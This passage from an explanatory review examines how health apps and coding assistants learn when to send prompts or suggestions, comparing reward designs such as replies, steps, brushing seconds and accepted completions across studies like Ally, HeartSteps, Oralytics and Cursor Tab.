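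The *static* model was trained on data from the first study's iPhone users and never updated. The *adaptive* model averaged two predictions, one from a model trained on the first study's data and one from a model the app retrained on the participant's own replies. Two or three times a day, the app picked a random time and then randomly chose how to deliver the greeting. In the control condition, it sent the greeting immediately. In the static and adaptive conditions, it sent the greeting only when the model predicted a quick reply, checking every five minutes. The adaptive model was supposed to come into use after a participant's first week, but a software fault delayed it, and only 61 people received a greeting timed by it.

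| Outcome | Random timing | Static model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within ten minutes | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| Any reply | 66% | 74% | 73% |
| At least two replies within ten minutes | 27% | 36% | 30% |
| Average delay | 91 minutes | 74 minutes | 87 minutes |

The static model increased quick replies by 38%, and the gain was almost as large when the researchers compared each person's replies under the two conditions. The adaptive model's 15% gain could easily be due to chance, though both models detectably increased the share of greetings that people answered at all.

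Quick replies to randomly timed greetings fell over the three weeks, while replies to the static model's greetings held roughly steady. Quick replies to the adaptive model rose by an estimated 0.9 percentage points a day, but that trend too could be due to chance. Conversation engagement rose by 1.6 points a day, which is less likely to be due to chance. The adaptive model sent only 241 messages, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that it was learning.

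The researchers' method of counting messages probably exaggerates the static model's advantage. If a model predicted no quick reply for half an hour, the app sent the greeting anyway and recorded it as a control message. Mishra and colleagues argue that 31 minutes after a random time is still a random time. But by then a model had predicted no quick reply at every moment it checked, so if the model works at all, these greetings arrived at unusually bad times. Counting them as controls lowers the control group's response rate and leaves the static model's failures out of its results.

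The totals suggest roughly how often this happened. The app was supposed to choose the control and static conditions equally often, but it recorded 1,091 control messages and 691 static ones. If all the reclassified greetings came from the static model, there were about 200 of them. If people answered a fifth of those within ten minutes, moving them back would leave quick replies at about 35% for the static model and 30% for random timing, a relative gain of 15% instead of 38%. If people answered only a tenth, there would be no gain. Mishra and colleagues could settle this by comparing all messages by the condition the app first chose for them.

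Other evidence on live predictions is also mixed. Both Ally papers describe a trial by Morrison and others in which 77 people used a stress-management app. People responded to about as many notifications when a model chose the time as when they received one daily. Mishra and colleagues suggest that Morrison's models used less informative data and too little of it.

### Did people walk more?

Neither Ally paper shows whether messages sent when people were predicted to be receptive led to more walking than other messages. Mishra and colleagues treat effectiveness as outside their study's scope and report no step counts for the three conditions. The app collected step counts to set its goals, so they could in principle have compared how far people walked after static and control messages. That comparison still would not have shown whether people walked more after a message than they would have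 with no message.

People in the original Ally trial reportedly walked an average of 438 more steps a day than before the programme began. But the trial also gave them goals, and gave some of them money, so the rise isn't evidence about timing.

The original trial did randomise some of its messages. *Which Components of a Smartphone Walking App Help Users to Reach Personalized Step Goals?* (Kramer, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) reports that daily cash payments increased physical activity in the short term, but that the self-monitoring prompts had no detectable effect. Ally sent these prompts between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., when people were most likely to reply quickly.

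This is the best evidence from Ally that a good time to get replies isn't necessarily a good time to get people to walk, but it is far from decisive. Most of the prompts got no quick reply, so averaging across all of them could have hidden a benefit limited to the few that did. Kramer and colleagues also report that engagement with the prompts was low and that 30% of participants stopped using the app.

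### A virtuous cycle or a good week

Künzler and colleagues found that people who replied more also reached more of their step goals. Across participants, the share of goals reached correlated with the share of greetings answered at all (0.53) and within ten minutes (0.42). People were also up to 62% more likely to reach their goal on days when they answered more greetings, and after reaching a goal they replied more the next day. The researchers speculate that replying helps people reach their goals, which makes them more receptive, in a "virtuous cycle", but say their data can't establish cause.

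A simpler explanation is motivation. Someone keen on the programme opens its messages and goes for walks, and might do either without the other. The day-by-day analysis allowed for lasting differences between people, but a person's keenness also changes over time. The same person may do both in an enthusiastic first week and neither during a week with flu.

The order of events within a day also weakens the case for the cycle. A reply to the 8 p.m. greeting can't have caused the steps someone took that morning, but it counts towards the day's response rate. The app's dashboard displayed the step count all day, so people who had already reached their goal may have been happier to answer.

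Replies at any time correlated more strongly with reaching goals than quick replies did, and their day-by-day association was also stronger (up to 62%, against up to 30% for quick replies). If catching people at the right moment were what got them walking, quick replies should have been the better predictor. Replies therefore seem to reflect how committed someone was that day more than whether a greeting came at a good moment.

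The cash payments offer a rough test of the cycle's second half, in which success makes people more receptive. The payments increased walking, but Künzler and colleagues found no significant effect on any measure of receptivity. The test is weak because a modest increase in walking might raise replies by too little to detect. A better test of the first half would randomise something that makes people reply, possibly Mishra and colleagues' timing models, and then count the goals people reach.

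Carrying the phone could produce the same pattern. If the phone counts the steps, it will record more walking, and more quick replies, on days when it is in a pocket than on days when it is on a desk.

### Holding the phone and being able to move

Most of the predictors in the Ally studies are better evidence of where the phone is than of its owner's readiness to walk. An unlocked screen, several unlocks in five minutes and a battery that isn't fully charged all suggest that the phone is in someone's hand or nearby. Künzler and colleagues treat battery and Wi-Fi as stand-ins for other conditions, such as being indoors.

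Physical activity is the exception, but it is awkward to use in a walking coach. iPhone users were more likely to reply when they were already walking than when they were still, so a model trained on replies would learn to favour messaging people who are walking. HeartSteps sent nothing at those times.

*Multi-Stage Receptivity Model for Mobile Just-In-Time Health Intervention* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2019) separates noticing a prompt from acting on it. The study's app suggested standing up and moving for a minute whenever someone had been still for an hour. Over three weeks, participants reported whether they had noticed each prompt, whether they were available to move, and whether they did. The analysis covers 3,163 prompts to 24 people. They noticed 2,051, were available for 1,657 of those, and acted on 589, or 19% of all prompts.

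| What the person was doing | Prompts | Noticed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for bed | 55 | 89% | 2% |
| Watching videos | 272 | 86% | 32% |
| Working or studying | 1,216 | 82% | 25% |
| Just after waking up | 30 | 77% | 60% |
| In conversation | 96 | 74% | 24% |
| In a class or meeting | 198 | 71% | 1% |

People getting ready for bed noticed more prompts than any other group in the table but acted on one of 55. Several described lying in bed holding their phones. People who had just woken up noticed fewer prompts but acted on most of them, usually because they were about to get up anyway. Both groups are small, but the contrast is large, and a policy tuned to find people on their phones would target the bedtime group. Prompts at bedtime resemble Omar's 21:00 prompt, which he readily accepts from the sofa.

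Replies may also fail to show how tired someone is. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, more tired people were less likely to act on a prompt, but no less likely to notice it or to say they were available. Being absorbed in a task made all three less likely.

Some of the 589 breaks would probably have happened anyway, because 34% included a trip to the toilet and 16% a drink of water. Only 9% included stretching or exercise. But one participant said the alarm stopped him from putting off going to the toilet. The app never withheld prompts at random, so nobody can tell how many breaks it added.

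*PULSE* (2026) describes an AI agent that predicts when cancer survivors might benefit from emotional support. The paper distinguishes between wanting support and being available for it. It also cautions that accurate predictions alone do not show that acting on them improves outcomes.

### Asking people to describe their day

An app could instead ask its users in advance when they expect to be reachable. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues built their voice agent to do this. They argue that a person's account of their day can convey when they expect to be willing to act, not only when they expect to be free. A language model turns the conversation into a structured record of events, places and free periods, which another system could use to time its prompts.

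It was hard to turn conversation into a timetable because people mentioned events out of order, gave vague times and left out things they assumed the agent knew. When the 16 participants checked the agent's record of their day, they pointed out missing events, wrong times and events in the wrong order. One had said that he would start studying at 2 p.m., but the record showed him as free from 2 to 6. A walking app that relied on this record would have prompted him while he was studying.

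Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend that the agent say in plain language what it has understood and ask whether that is right. They also suggest adding walks to trips people already make, such as by taking a longer route home from work. One participant had expected the agent to propose this, since he already walked home.

The study took place in a laboratory. The agent sent no prompts afterwards and nobody measured walking, so it is unknown whether prompts timed this way would work better than the static model's or random ones. A morning forecast also can't predict a bad night's sleep or a meeting that overruns, and participants sometimes described a typical day instead of the one ahead.

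Still, the user's account has an advantage for a timing policy, because it doesn't depend on what people tap when a message arrives. It could also be combined with sensors, with users saying which parts of the day are open to prompts and sensors ruling out moments when they are driving or already walking.

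## Health apps that learned when or what to send

Ally's models learned to predict replies. Other health apps have learned from rewards as different as a student's "yes" and the number of seconds someone spends brushing their teeth. Five of them differ in what earned the reward and in whether frequent prompts reduced it:

| App | What the algorithm chose | What earned a reward | Limit or charge on prompts | Comparison group |
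|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogMe | Which task to suggest | Saying yes | None | None |
| PAUL | When to send reminders | A run or walk within the hour | At most 14 a week | None |
| DIAMANTE | Which texts to send, and in which part of the day | Steps over the coming day | None | Random texts, or a weekly question only |
| Later HeartSteps | Whether to send, five times a day | Steps in the next half hour | Estimated loss of future steps | None |
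| Oralytics | Whether to send before each brushing | Seconds of good brushing | Cost after many recent prompts | None |

### A reward for saying yes

*Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* describes a two-week study of LogMe, an Android app that suggested short well-being tasks to 70 students at an Indian university. Between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., the app sent a notification five minutes before each hour, when classes end and students often check their phones. The students answered 8,162 notifications and missed 2,525.

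A student who tapped a notification reported what they were doing, from a list of ten activities, and whether they were with anyone. The app then suggested a task, such as stretching or listening to music, and asked whether they would do it then. The algorithm received a reward of 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "yes, but not feasible right now", and 0 for "no". The researchers had told students that they only had to report their willingness, not do the task, and the app didn't record whether anybody did it. The algorithm chose what to suggest only after a student opened a notification, so it couldn't learn anything from missed ones.

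The algorithm used *Thompson sampling*, a bandit method that three of the other apps also use in some form. For each task, it keeps a range of plausible average rewards, which narrows as answers come in. It draws one value at random from each range and suggests the task with the highest value. A task with few answers has a wide range, so the algorithm still suggests it occasionally.

The paper reports the average reward in each situation but not how often the algorithm chose each task, so it doesn't show whether pleasant tasks displaced demanding ones. The algorithm's starting estimates give a hint. Before the study, 19 students said which of 16 tasks they could do during each of the ten activities. The researchers used the share who said yes as the starting estimate, and dropped a task from any activity where the share was below 40%. For someone relaxing, watching funny videos started at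 0.97, writing a journal at 0.79 and going for a short walk at 0.74. But the estimates didn't consistently favour easy tasks. Stretching also started at 0.97 for someone relaxing, and the researchers dropped playing a mobile game from seven of the ten activities, the same number as journal writing.

A clearer problem is that the reward favours tasks that students are already doing. All 19 students said they could eat something they liked while eating, and 15 said they could go for a short walk while walking. An honest "yes" to either suggestion earns the full reward even though the student's behaviour hasn't changed. This may be partly why the average reward was highest during exercise and second highest during meals. It was lowest when students were relaxing, although at least 14 of the 19 had thought every task feasible then, so having time for a task evidently didn't make students want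 to do it.

Students near the sports facilities answered the smallest share of notifications, but their answers gave the highest average reward. A timing policy would therefore avoid the sports facilities if it were rewarded for answers and favour them if it were rewarded for agreement. Those who answered may already have stopped playing, so the high reward might not apply to the others.

The researchers report that the average reward exceeded a baseline of 0.5 in every activity. This is a low bar, because picking among the three answers at random would also average 0.5 and the researchers had already removed the least feasible tasks. No group of students received randomly chosen tasks, so the study doesn't show how much the algorithm's learning added.

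### A reward for exercise

*Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (Wang, Sporrel and colleagues, 2021) tested PAUL, a Dutch app that encourages people to run or walk. Every hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., an algorithm decided whether to send a reminder, up to a limit of 14 a week. It based the decision on the hour, the weekday, the user's calendar, the time since the last run and the last reminder, and the number of reminders left that week. The algorithm received a reward of 1 if the user exercised before the next hourly decision and 0 otherwise.

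Wang and colleagues used this reward only before the study began, to train the policy in simulation. They drew on records of about 440,000 runs by more than 10,000 people to learn when, and in what weather, people who struggle to keep up running tend to start a run. The reminders then lasted only a week, too short for the policy to adapt to individuals. The records also show when people run without a reminder, which may not be when a reminder makes a difference.

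Eleven people enrolled, and Wang and colleagues analysed data from seven. The app sent no reminders for the first three weeks, then sent 79 in the fourth. Participants tapped 18 of them. Wang and colleagues report in the abstract that participants reacted to 83.3% of reminders within 50 minutes, but that percentage counts only the tapped reminders. Participants reacted to 15 of those 18 within 50 minutes, which is 19% of all the reminders sent.

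User 3 tapped most of the reminders but recorded no exercise after any of them. Users 2, 4 and 7 tapped only a few but did exercise. If taps had been the reward, user 3 would have looked like the app's best result. However, PAUL recorded exercise only when someone pressed a button to start a session, so user 3 may have taken walks that the app missed. User 3 also told the interviewer that one reminder a day would be ideal, because a day soon goes by without one. The taps may therefore have been a fair sign that user 3 welcomed the reminders.

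Participants recorded six runs or walks in the reminder week, compared with an average of just under five a week over the previous three weeks (14 in total). Four of the six came within five hours after a reminder, but this is weak evidence that the reminders caused them. Participants received an average of 1.6 reminders a day. If these were at least five hours apart, they covered about eight hours of each day, and much of the exercise people would have done anyway would have fallen within those hours. The study had no comparison group, such as one that received reminders at random times, to show how often this happens.

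In the questionnaires, four of the seven participants wanted about an hour between a reminder and their exercise, and one wanted more than two hours. The reward counted only exercise within the hour, so an algorithm that kept learning would often have earned no reward for giving people the notice they wanted.

The interviews also show that the same person can find one reminder useful and another demoralising. User 7 ran only once in the four weeks, after a reminder, but also described repeatedly thinking "Now I can't" when reminders came at impossible times, and said that it felt like giving up. User 7 said this was a reason to delete the app, but not necessarily to move less. Another participant said that no reminders had arrived, although the log shows that everyone tapped at least one, so participants' memories are an imperfect check on the log.

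### Learned messages against random ones

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial that compared texts chosen by a learning algorithm with texts chosen at random, in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. For one group, the algorithm chose whether to send feedback on the previous day's steps, a motivational message, both or neither, and in which of four periods between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. to send them. Its reward was the number of steps the person took over the coming day. A second group received random selections from the same texts. All three groups received a weekly question about mood, and the control group received nothing else.

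| Group | Daily steps at the start | Estimated gain | Daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned texts | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Weekly question only | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The group with learned texts gained much more than the other two groups. But it also started lowest, and it finished only 46 steps a day ahead of the group with random texts. Part of its gain could be a return to a more usual level.

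The statistical analysis probably overstates how certain the result is, because it allowed for differences in people's starting levels but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend. Aguilera and colleagues also analysed 168 people instead of the planned 276, and they excluded anyone with fewer than 28 days of step data because the algorithm would have had too little to learn from. The trial is encouraging evidence for a reward based on activity, but it needs repeating.

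The study also can't isolate the effect of timing, because the algorithm changed which messages people received and how many. Compared with random selection, the algorithm sent more messages about the benefits of walking and opportunities to walk, and fewer meant to build confidence. It left out the feedback message 6.0% of the time and the motivational message 9.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% and 24.3% under random selection. As a result, it sent about 1.85 messages a day instead of 1.56, or 18% more.

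The algorithm was rewarded for steps and not penalized for burdening users, so it learned to send more messages. This may have been the right choice for these users, since a straight-line fit shows their steps rising over the 24 weeks and gives no sign that the extra messages wore them out. But sending more messages wasn't enough by itself, since people who received random texts almost daily gained no more steps than those who received a weekly question.

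### How HeartSteps estimates delayed costs

Suggestions became less effective over the first HeartSteps trial, so the team designed the next algorithm to account for the effect of each prompt on later ones. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm and its first users, who were in a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. As in the first trial, the app decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion, then counts steps over the next 30 minutes. The reward is the logarithm of that count, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts for about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

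The algorithm keeps a running record of recent prompts, which Liao and colleagues call the *dosage*:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision, or + 0 if not

Suppose Omar's dosage starts at zero and he receives a suggestion at all five times on Monday. His dosage reaches 4.5, and after three days without messages it is still 2.1. If the app sent him something before every decision, the dosage would climb towards 20. Suggestions to stand up and stretch also count, because they too can be a burden.

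Each night the algorithm estimates what another prompt would cost in later steps:

delayed cost = discount × (expected future reward after silence − expected future reward after a prompt)

This harm depends on the dosage. The algorithm then calculates the probability that a suggestion's immediate benefit exceeds its delayed harm, and sends the suggestion with that probability. It keeps the probability between 10% and 80% so that it can continue learning and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

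Suppose the algorithm estimates the immediate benefit at 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.10. If the delayed harm is zero, a suggestion has an 84% chance of being worthwhile, and the algorithm sends it with the maximum probability of 80%. If Omar has had many recent prompts and the delayed harm is 0.15, the probability of sending falls to 31%.

To learn from one person's data, Liao and colleagues had to assume that a prompt affects the future only by raising the dosage. The algorithm therefore treats a suggestion that interrupts Omar's only free half hour as having the same delayed effect as one he is glad to receive at lunchtime, if his dosage is the same. It can learn that suggestions work less well in certain situations, but not that they do more lasting harm in some situations than in others.

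The discount also limits how far ahead the algorithm plans. In all three rounds of simulation, the best value was 0.9 per decision. With five decisions a day, a reward a week from now counts about 2.5% as much as an immediate one. The algorithm can account for a few days of fatigue, but it gives almost no weight to the risk that Omar will delete the app next month.

Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users based on the 37 people in the first HeartSteps trial. It earned more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of the 37. Accounting for the delayed negative effects of prompts may not explain all of this improvement, because the algorithm is also less sensitive to errors in predicting how much people walk without a prompt.

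In early data from eight real users, seven improved, and the average user took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision point than in the first week, when they wore a step tracker but had no app. There was no comparison group, so the increase could reflect the app's other features or the season as much as the timing of its suggestions.

The algorithm was slow to cut back on suggestions for two of these users. For one, the estimated benefit of suggestions fell below zero, but the algorithm kept sending them with a probability between 20% and 40%, or one or two a day if the user was always available. The other user responded well at first and received many suggestions. That user's response began to weaken around 10 July, but the probability of sending didn't start to fall until about 16 July, some 30 decisions later. Liao and colleagues concluded that the algorithm sent the first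 user too many suggestions and was too slow to send the second user fewer, and they began revising it.

The trial went on to include 91 users, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023). All of them went through the same sequence of periods, including a week when suggestions were sent with fixed probabilities. That week provides a baseline, but comparing it with a later period can't separate the effect of learning from the effects of time.

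### Oralytics and the price of a prompt

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, works with an electric toothbrush that senses how long and how hard someone brushes. An hour before each of the user's two usual brushing times, its algorithm decides whether to send an encouraging message. The algorithm learns whether to send a message on each occasion, but it can't change the timing.

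Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as

reward = brushing score − cost of the prompt

The brushing score is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180 so that the algorithm doesn't encourage overbrushing. Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The cost is zero if the app stays silent. If it sends a message, the cost depends on the past week, with recent days counting for more. These are the costs that the team planned to use, in the same units as the brushing score:

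| Share of recent occasions with a message | User averages over 111 seconds | User averages 111 seconds or less |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Over 80% | 200 | 100 |

Suppose someone usually brushes for 115 seconds and has received messages on 60% of recent occasions. If another message would lengthen the next session to 125 seconds, sending it scores 25 after a 100-point penalty, while staying silent scores 115. The algorithm should stay silent, although the message would help a little. The penalty almost amounts to a ban on messages for this person, because a message would have to add an average of 100 seconds to offset it and the brushing score is capped at 180.

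Trella and colleagues based the numbers on assumptions about burden because they had no measurements of it. Their earlier studies had recorded people's brushing but had never sent them messages. The team assumed that a message never makes the next brushing session worse, that too many messages make later ones less effective, and that good brushers lose patience sooner. The last assumption fits the trial with medical interns, in which messages seemed to help only after bad weeks.

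In simulations by Trella and colleagues, the algorithm with no penalty for burdening users did worst in every test. The simulated users were built to become less responsive at exactly the thresholds in the penalty formula, so the result shows that the penalty helps if burden works as the designers expect. It can't show whether burden does work that way. The designers used the penalty only to guide each algorithm's learning and judged the algorithms by brushing alone, so the result also shows that subtracting a penalty can improve the outcome they care about.

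### What the algorithm learned about brushing

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles used Oralytics for 70 days each. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven patients, leaving 72 for analysis.

With 140 decisions per person, the algorithm had too little data to learn each user's habits separately, so it pooled everyone's data and updated a single policy each Sunday. When the team later simulated the trial, pooling led to an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 for a version that learned separately for each person. The difference is too small to matter for dental health, but it suggests that individual learning offers no advantage at this scale.

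A learning algorithm can appear to have discovered something when it has only followed a run of chance results. To test for this, the team used the method from *Did we personalize?*. They simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that messages had no effect in a given situation, and checked whether the algorithm's estimates for that situation drifted as far as they had in the real trial.

The evidence that messages helped passed this check in only one situation, in the evening when the person had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received messages on about 20% of recent occasions and hadn't opened the app the day before. The algorithm also learned that messages were ineffective in the morning for someone who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received messages on 45% of occasions and had opened the app the day before. A third pattern, in which messages seemed to help poor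 brushers in the morning, could easily have been due to chance.

In these results, the message was worth sending to someone who had not opened the app but not to someone who had. The two situations also differ in time of day, brushing and recent messages, so app use alone may not explain the contrast. Still, a policy trained on app openings as a sign of receptivity could easily have learned to send messages to the wrong person.

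Each morning the system prepared a new schedule of messages, but a phone downloaded it only when its owner opened the app. Until then, the phone followed the last schedule it had received. People who hadn't opened the app, whom a message might help most, therefore got messages chosen using older information.

It's hard to tell how much the penalty for prompting contributed. In three-quarters of the trial data, the share of recent occasions with a message was no higher than about 45%, below the lowest planned threshold of 50%. The penalty may have kept messages rare, or the algorithm may have found few occasions when messages helped, so that the penalty was hardly needed. Trella and colleagues didn't also run a version without the penalty. They left the trial's main health results for a separate analysis, so the evidence that the algorithm learned something doesn't yet show that it improved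 anyone's brushing.

### Can caps and costs fix a timing policy?

A cap on reminders is the simplest protection against fatigue, and PAUL's seems to have worked fairly well. Most participants said the reminders rarely annoyed or interrupted them, and only one turned them off for several days. But three of the seven thought there were too few reminders, two thought there were too many, and two were satisfied. In the interviews, some wanted two or three a week and others wanted two a day.

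User 5 suggested a better rule, in which a user sets a goal of exercising three times a week, chooses the days in advance and receives three reminders. This caps reminders according to the user's stated goal, so nobody has to guess how many the user will tolerate. The rule assumes that the user can plan the week, but other participants preferred to decide each day.

A cap on messages can also become a target. Wang and colleagues designed PAUL's algorithm to choose good moments for the maximum number of reminders, and in practice it sent 81% of those allowed. The minimum sending probability in HeartSteps has a similar effect. With a 10% minimum, someone who is always available will get a suggestion about every two days, even if suggestions have never helped them. One trial prompt a fortnight would be easier to justify for someone who clearly gets no benefit.

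A penalty based on recent prompts is better than a flat penalty per message because it makes the algorithm more likely to leave gaps in which the user can recover. However, neither HeartSteps nor Oralytics increases the penalty at bad times of day. If LogMe's designers had added either penalty to their reward, the app would have made fewer suggestions, but it would still have selected for the ones that were easiest to agree to.

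Both penalties also depend on the number of prompts, not on how people feel about them. Asking people would be more accurate, but questions are a burden too. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats measuring as a separate decision that can do its own delayed harm. In tests on simulated users based on 42 HeartSteps participants, an algorithm that always measured did best when measuring did no harm. When measuring did slight harm, an algorithm that never measured led at first, but one that chose when to measure improved faster later on. A short trial could therefore make occasional questions look unhelpful even if they would help over a year.

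Software faults can stop messages from reaching people, so teams need to check how many messages arrive as well as how many the algorithm selects. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks used in trials of Oralytics and of MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use. Both trials checked for unreasonable numbers of prompts and for sending probabilities outside the permitted range, and neither problem occurred. But early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any messages scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but another part of the system was sending blank schedules to some phones. If nobody had noticed, the algorithm might have learned from undelivered messages that messaging was useless.

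When the algorithm failed, both systems could fall back on sending prompts with a probability of 50%. That keeps the data useful for research, but it more than doubles the expected number of prompts for someone whose policy had settled on a probability of 20%. Falling back to the user's own recent average, or to sending nothing, would burden the user less.

A larger Oralytics trial is under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a registry listing, lists a planned enrolment of 230 people, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, everyone will receive standard instruction and feedback, and one group will also receive coaching with learned timing, frequency and content. After 19 weeks, the trial should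 show whether the coaching as a whole improves brushing, but not how much the learned timing contributes.

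## Coding assistants trained on accepted suggestions

When a programmer pauses, a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot can show the code it predicts will come next, in grey text at the cursor. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type rejects it. The assistant decides at almost every pause whether to show a suggestion, and its makers usually learn the programmer's response within seconds. Several companies have used these responses to decide when to show suggestions, to train the models that write them, or both. They have also published some of the problems they ran into.

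### The time a suggestion saves

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, proposed that an assistant should show a suggestion only if it can expect to save the programmer time. Checking a suggestion takes time whether or not it is any good. Programmers who accept it may then have to edit it, and those who reject it have to write the code themselves. If writing takes as long after a rejection as it would have with no suggestion, then

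expected saving = p × (writing time − editing time) − checking time − waiting time

where p is the probability of acceptance, and waiting time counts only if the programmer is waiting for the suggestion to appear. The saving is positive when

p > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Below this threshold the assistant should stay silent. It is Horvitz's rule with benefits and costs measured in seconds.

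Nadia, a hypothetical programmer, is about to write a short function. The assistant could suggest either the whole function or only its first word, "return", without making her wait.

| | Whole function | "return" |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write it herself | 60 seconds | 1 second |
| Time to check it | 8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Time to edit it if she accepts | 12 seconds | 0 |
| Chance she accepts | 30% | 70% |
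| Threshold | 17% | 80% |
| Expected saving | 6.4 seconds | −0.1 seconds |

Nadia accepts "return" more than twice as often as the function, but on average it slows her down slightly. The function is worth showing even though she usually rejects it.

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't calculate such thresholds from Copilot's logs. Their best model of how long programmers would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation, little better than guessing the median. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. The logs record when a suggestion appeared and what the programmer did about it, but not whether the programmer spent that time reading it, thinking about something else or looking at documentation.

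That left acceptance, which they could predict better. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, their model scored the accepted one higher about 78% of the time. They proposed hiding suggestions whose predicted chance of acceptance falls below a fixed cut-off. This is safe if the cut-off is lower than every suggestion's true threshold. For Nadia, the cut-off would have to be below 17%, so "return" would stay on the screen.

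### Hiding suggestions that people would reject

Mozannar and colleagues tested the idea on two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth. One model predicted acceptance before Copilot had generated a suggestion, which saves computing, and another predicted it afterwards. The researchers already knew how people had responded, so they could count what each version of the filter would have hidden. These are the results for every 1,000 suggestions:

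| | Hidden | Hidden although people had accepted them | Acceptance rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 22.5% |
| Cautious filter | 253 | 13 | 28% |
| Aggressive filter | 529 | 46 | 38% |

Mozannar and colleagues estimated the last acceptance rate at 45.6%. This is an overestimate, as they expected, because they subtracted only about 10 of the 46 lost acceptances.

The aggressive filter would hide 483 unwanted suggestions, but also a fifth of the ones that programmers had accepted. This is worthwhile if the accepted suggestions it hides were mostly single words, but may not be if they were mostly whole functions. The acceptance rate rises in both cases. Replaying old logs also can't show how people would have worked with fewer suggestions.

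De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, report live experiments at JetBrains, which makes programming software. They randomly gave some users a filter trained on acceptance. Across three programming languages, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% and reduced explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, by 16% to 37%. But the share of users' code that came from completions, the measure JetBrains relies on most, also fell by 10% to 14%.

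Each language had fewer than 300 users, and the falls in completed code could be due to chance. A larger experiment with about 3,500 users tested an additional filter that acts before the system generates a suggestion. The filter raised acceptance by 2.7% and lowered the share of completed code by 2.4%, a small but statistically detectable loss. Users may not mind typing slightly more in return for fewer distractions, but a team that looked only at the acceptance rate would have missed the loss.

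The larger experiment also shows why replayed logs can mislead. The filter blocked around 20% of the requests that reached it, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think people changed how they worked when they saw fewer suggestions, and so gave the system more opportunities to make them.

A filter can also raise the acceptance rate by learning which developers tend to accept suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. The strongest predictors of acceptance included how often the developer had accepted suggestions before and which version of the editor they used. Neither measures whether a suggestion would save time. The filter's predictions could also become self-fulfilling, because a developer who rejects a run of poor suggestions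 may then be shown too few to discover that newer ones are better.

The logs don't record what the programmer was doing when a suggestion appeared, which may matter more for timing than what they do record. In earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, choosing from twelve states. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. Two programmers can respond differently to the same suggestion in the same code because one is stuck and the other is in the middle of a thought.

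### Cursor's price for a rejected suggestion

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, went further than filtering. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains its suggestion model, Tab, directly on acceptances and rejections. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor can release an updated model and collect the user responses it needs for the next round of training within about two hours.

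Suppose the designers want Tab to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.40 the expected reward is 0.15, so showing the suggestion is better than showing nothing. At p = 0.10 it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Training on this reward pushes Tab towards the 25% rule without a separate model of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration. Their actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

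The simplified reward gives one point for each acceptance and subtracts a quarter of a point for each suggestion shown. Like a fixed penalty on Omar's prompts, this deduction doesn't change which option ranks first. Nadia's "return" would average 0.45 points and the whole function 0.05. If her chance of accepting the function fell to 20%, Tab would learn to withhold it, even though showing it would still save her 1.6 seconds on average. The reward therefore has to account for the size of the suggestion, as Cursor's full version does.

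The newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. That looks like an improvement for anyone who finds rejected suggestions distracting.

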